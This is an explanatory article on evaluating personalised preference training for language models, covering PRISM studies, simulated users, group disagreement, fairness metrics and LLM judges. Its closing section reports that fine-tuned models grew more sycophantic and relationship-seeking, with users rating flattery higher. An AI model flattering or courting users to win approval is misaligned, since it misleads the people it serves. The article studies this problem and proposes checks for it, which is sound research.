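Evaluation should start with individual users, on prompts that the model hasn't trained on. For a reward model, the natural score is the share of a user's held-out choices that it predicts correctly. For a policy, the users themselves should compare its replies with a baseline's. The developer can then average the scores over all users and within each group, and report the worst-group score and the gap between groups.

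Each of these numbers can be misleading on its own. In this invented example, 80% of users belong to the majority, and each score is the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Model | Majority | Minority | Average over users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before personalisation | 70 | 60 | 68.0 | 10 |
| Version 1 | 78 | 50 | 72.4 | 28 |
| Version 2 | 58 | 57 | 57.8 | 1 |
| Version 3 | 72 | 66 | 70.8 | 6 |

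Version 1 has the highest average, but the minority's score fell by 10 points and predictions for that group are now no better than chance. Version 2 has the smallest gap between the groups because it performs badly for both. Only version 3 is better for both groups, and readers need the separate scores to see this.

Developers should test the model separately on new users, varying the amount of data from each. They should also measure its general ability and safety before and after training, since users' ratings may not cover either.

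### What PRISM can show

PRISM, which Personalized RLHF and PEBS both used, is one of the few public datasets that link ratings to individual people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe how they collected its 68,371 ratings. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted a model to behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

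This comes to about 46 ratings per person, which isn't much data for learning someone's preferences. People also wrote their own prompts, so two users' ratings may differ because they asked about different things. All the participants used English, and the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models were told to stay within 50 words, so users had little chance to show a preference for detailed answers.

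The dataset shows how an average can hide a minority's losses. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a sample of Americans choose one model for everybody. Compared with a representative sample of 100, a sample of 100 white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population better but non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model among Americans was their top choice only 45% of the time when it was an option.

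*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports much stronger disagreement among 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models. The average correlation between individual users' rankings of the models and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The large difference between the two scoring methods suggests that the lower figure partly reflects noise. Comparing rankings from two halves of each user's votes would show how much.

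### Personalisation tested on the people it was for

The best test on real users is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each participant talked with four unlabelled models. The first was Llama-3.1-8B as Meta released it. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third used the Personalized RLHF method with DPO to learn an embedding for each participant. The fourth was an untuned Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

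| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal embedding | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everybody's preferences. Adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. It may have been so small because a few dozen ratings per person provided little to learn from. Changing tastes are probably not the main reason, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted.

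Participants also tended to choose longer replies, and the fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original. After adjustment for length, the personal model's lead over the original remained significant, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users can supply as many comparisons as a developer wants, and their preferences are known exactly, so they are good for checking whether a method can recover a preference. But their creators decide how much they disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often at least one user disagreed with the others in three datasets. This happened on every pair of replies in P-SOUPS, which follows the opposing instructions of Personalized Soups, and on 87% of pairs in Personal-LLM, which builds users from existing reward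 models. Among five real annotators of Reddit summaries, it happened on 49%.

Simulated users in these datasets are also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Returning PRISM participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues therefore define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. The five Reddit annotators each agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time. If they would repeat their own choices 90% of the time, which Dong and colleagues think is about the most to expect, a personal reward could gain roughly 3 to 9 percentage points over a perfect model of the majority. Personalisation looks far more valuable on P-SOUPS, where the majority vote matches each user only 51% to 59% of the time.

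### 1,095 raters in two countries

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied groups instead of individuals in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety filtering.

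According to the abstract, men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 in the appendix, which is a smaller difference than "18% less toxic" suggests. The last column below shows what each odds ratio would mean if half of the comparison group's ratings were above a given point on the scale.

| Groups | Quality | Odds ratio | Share above that point |
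|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any quality, but people within each group disagreed a great deal. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement about toxicity within the gender, political and ethnic groups was between 0.33 and 0.44. It is therefore hard to predict from someone's group how that person will rate a particular reply.

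Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's.

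The choice of raters clearly affects the model, but these results don't show which model is better for which group. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply, using the same standard for everyone. Black participants had seen more emotional awareness than white participants in the same replies, so they might rank the models differently from GPT-4o-mini. Having each group rate both models' replies would settle this.

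### Keeping disagreement, and DPO against GRPO

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling raters who disagree about toxicity. The table shows how much each lowered the toxicity score compared with no training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
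| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. More training data could explain part of that, because each reply had about three ratings. But averaging, which leaves one label per reply as a majority vote does, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Letting every rater influence the label seems to help. If two people find a reply harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority vote. The full-agreement version did worst, perhaps because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of replies.

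In the last experiment, the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. This is weak evidence against GRPO in general, because the result depends heavily on how the experiment scored new replies. GRPO has to score new replies during training, but the published reward formula converts a human rating into a number, and people had rated only the original replies. Ali and colleagues left PPO for future work.

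The experiment also shows that adding a second objective can reduce improvement on the first. DPO on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, and adding emotional awareness as an objective reduced that improvement by about a third. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084 instead of 0.068, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

### The personalization tax

Fine-tuning a reward model on one user's preferences can also damage abilities unrelated to taste, which Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already handled safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it separately on individual users' comparisons. Before and after, they tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers good replies to bad ones. On P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the fine-tuned models predicted users' choices better but did worse on safety and reasoning, by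 up to 20%. Little changed on the Reddit summaries, where the annotators mostly agreed.

A personal reward model with this problem could give high scores to unsafe replies, and PPO would then train the policy to write them. Dong and colleagues didn't train a policy, so the size of that effect is unknown, and a KL penalty might limit it. It is also unclear how much of the loss is due to personalisation, because fine-tuning on any narrow set of comparisons can weaken skills the model already had. The fairest baseline would be the same reward model fine-tuned on pooled comparisons from the same users.

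The rest of the evaluation compared eight methods, all using Llama 2 7B or its embeddings. The reward model from Personalized RLHF was the most accurate overall, up to 6% better than a separate model for each user. But the separate models worked better for a simulated user who agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show.

For new users, the best method was Group Preference Optimization, which learns from many people how to predict someone's choices from a few examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, it performed almost as well as a reward model trained on that person's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using a pooled one. These new users were simulated too, and even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of a real one.

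### Common and rare preferences

*PAFO* measures whether personal reward models work equally well for people with common and rare preferences. It gives each user a support rate, which is roughly the share of other users with the same preferences, and compares it with $a_u$, the model's accuracy for that user. Three numbers summarise the inequality:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma_a}{\mu_a}, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_u\sum_v |a_u-a_v|}{2N^2\mu_a}, \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{support}, a)}{\text{Var}(\text{support})}.$$

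Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the $N$ users. If the model is 90% accurate for one user and 50% for another, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.29 and the Gini coefficient is 0.14. APPA's fairness index depends on the CV of the groups' rewards rather than of users' accuracy. Unlike the CV and Gini coefficient, the slope shows which users get lower accuracy. A slope of 0.5 means accuracy rises by 5 points when another 10% of users share someone's preferences.

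PAFO's remedy begins with the specialised reward models for minority groups. It then trains a single model to match, on each comparison, the prediction of the specialist for that user's group. With $m$ for the difference between the two replies' scores and $m_g$ for the specialist's difference, the loss is

$$\alpha\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(\sigma(m_g),\,\sigma(m)\big).$$

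The first term fits the user's actual choice. The cross-entropy (CE) is lowest when the two models' probabilities are equal. The finished model needs the user's identity and history but not a group label.

The table shows accuracy (%) on two sets of simulated users. In the second set, DSP, each user prefers one of five styles, such as academic or literary, and three of the styles are rare.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
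|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| Personalized RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

Personal rewards don't guarantee that a model serves all groups equally well. Variational preference learning was no better for minorities than a pooled reward, and on DSP both were wrong about more than two thirds of the minority's choices. PAFO helped both groups compared with Personalized RLHF, the method it builds on, but on Personal-LLM it still left a 16-point gap between them. A minority specialist used alone scored 86.67% for that minority but lowered the majority's score to 74.47%.

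The Personal-LLM result is less certain than it appears in the table. The minority consists of 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so PAFO's lead over extra weighting amounts to 5 comparisons out of 300. Because of the settings used to generate the users, nearly every user also follows just one of ten existing reward models, so the 15 minority users may have only one or two distinct sets of preferences among them. With so few comparisons per user, about a third of the variance in accuracy between users is probably chance, which inflates the CV for every method. PAFO's lead of 4.8 points over Personalized RLHF on DSP is more convincing because DSP has 1,500 minority comparisons. Neither test involved real people, new users or a trained policy.

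### Language models as judges of personal fit

Recruiting real users is expensive, so many studies use a language model to judge whether a reply suits someone. The reported reliability of these judges varies widely, largely because studies compare them with different people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of 419 comparisons. The annotators were computer science students working from a profile of the user. *Puda* (2026) reports only moderate correlations (0.45 to 0.53) between a judge's scores for personalised suggestions and those given by eight people.

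Agreement with the actual user is harder to achieve. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) compared judges' choices between two options with users' own answers and found about 70% agreement, falling below 60% on some tasks. Agreement exceeded 80% on verdicts the judge marked as certain, so discarding uncertain verdicts helps. People other than the user did about as well as the judge overall. A judge can therefore agree with these outsiders 90% of the time and still be wrong about the user, because outsiders also have to guess the user's preferences.

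Kirk and colleagues measured the same problem in their study of returning participants. They had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using that person's survey answers. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it ranked the participant's own four conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it ranked conversations it had held itself, compared with 25% by chance. Averaged over all participants, its scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with people's. But when it read the real conversations, it put pooled training ahead of personal embeddings, reversing people's order on the one comparison that measures the benefit of personalisation.

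Showing a judge how the user has judged other replies can improve its accuracy. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) does this in two steps, first predicting whether the user would have any preference and then which reply they would prefer. The first step allows for indifference, which a forced choice hides.

A judge also needs to recognise when a preference is irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys lively gatherings and asks what to buy for a moody cat. With that preference in memory, models became much more likely to use words such as "lively" and "reunion". A judge that only checks replies against the user's profile could reward this mistake. The paper's judge instead compares each reply with what the user meant to ask, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

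### When pleasing a user becomes sycophancy

People sometimes give high ratings to replies that are bad for them, so even perfect agreement with users' ratings doesn't show that a model serves them well. One example is sycophancy, which means excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. If someone rates sycophantic replies highly, an individual reward fitted to their ratings will favour such replies, and PPO will then make them more common.

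The study of returning PRISM participants found both parts of this pattern. On scales from 1 to 10, the two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. Participants also rated sycophantic conversations higher, by an average of 2.25 points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after adjusting for length and other traits. GPT-5.4 scored the traits, and its scores were similar across repeated runs, but this doesn't show that people would give similar scores.

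But flattery explains only a small part of the fine-tuned models' appeal. Multiplying the rise in sycophancy by its effect on ratings gives about 1.1 points, and the same calculation for specificity, which also rose, gives about 2.2 points. These figures are rough because they rest on correlations, but they suggest that participants mainly liked getting more concrete answers. The main analysis combines the personal and pooled models, so it doesn't show that adapting to individuals makes sycophancy worse than ordinary preference training does.

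It is also unclear who should decide whether a warm or agreeable reply is bad for someone who likes it. Kirk and colleagues argued in the original PRISM paper that people's preferences can conflict with their interests, for example when they want humanlike models despite evidence of harm. The later experiment took about 52 minutes per person, which was too short to show whether anyone was worse off. Finding out would require following users for months and measuring more than their approval, such as whether the advice they took helped them.

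Adding a group reward does not prevent sycophancy if the reward comes from the same kind of ratings, since most of the group may also enjoy flattery. Using simulated users does not prevent it either, because GPT-4o favoured sycophantic replies about as much as the human participants did. A more direct check is to ask a model the same factual question several times, with the user stating a correct belief, a mistaken one or none. If the model's answer changes to match the user's belief, a higher satisfaction score should not count as an improvement.
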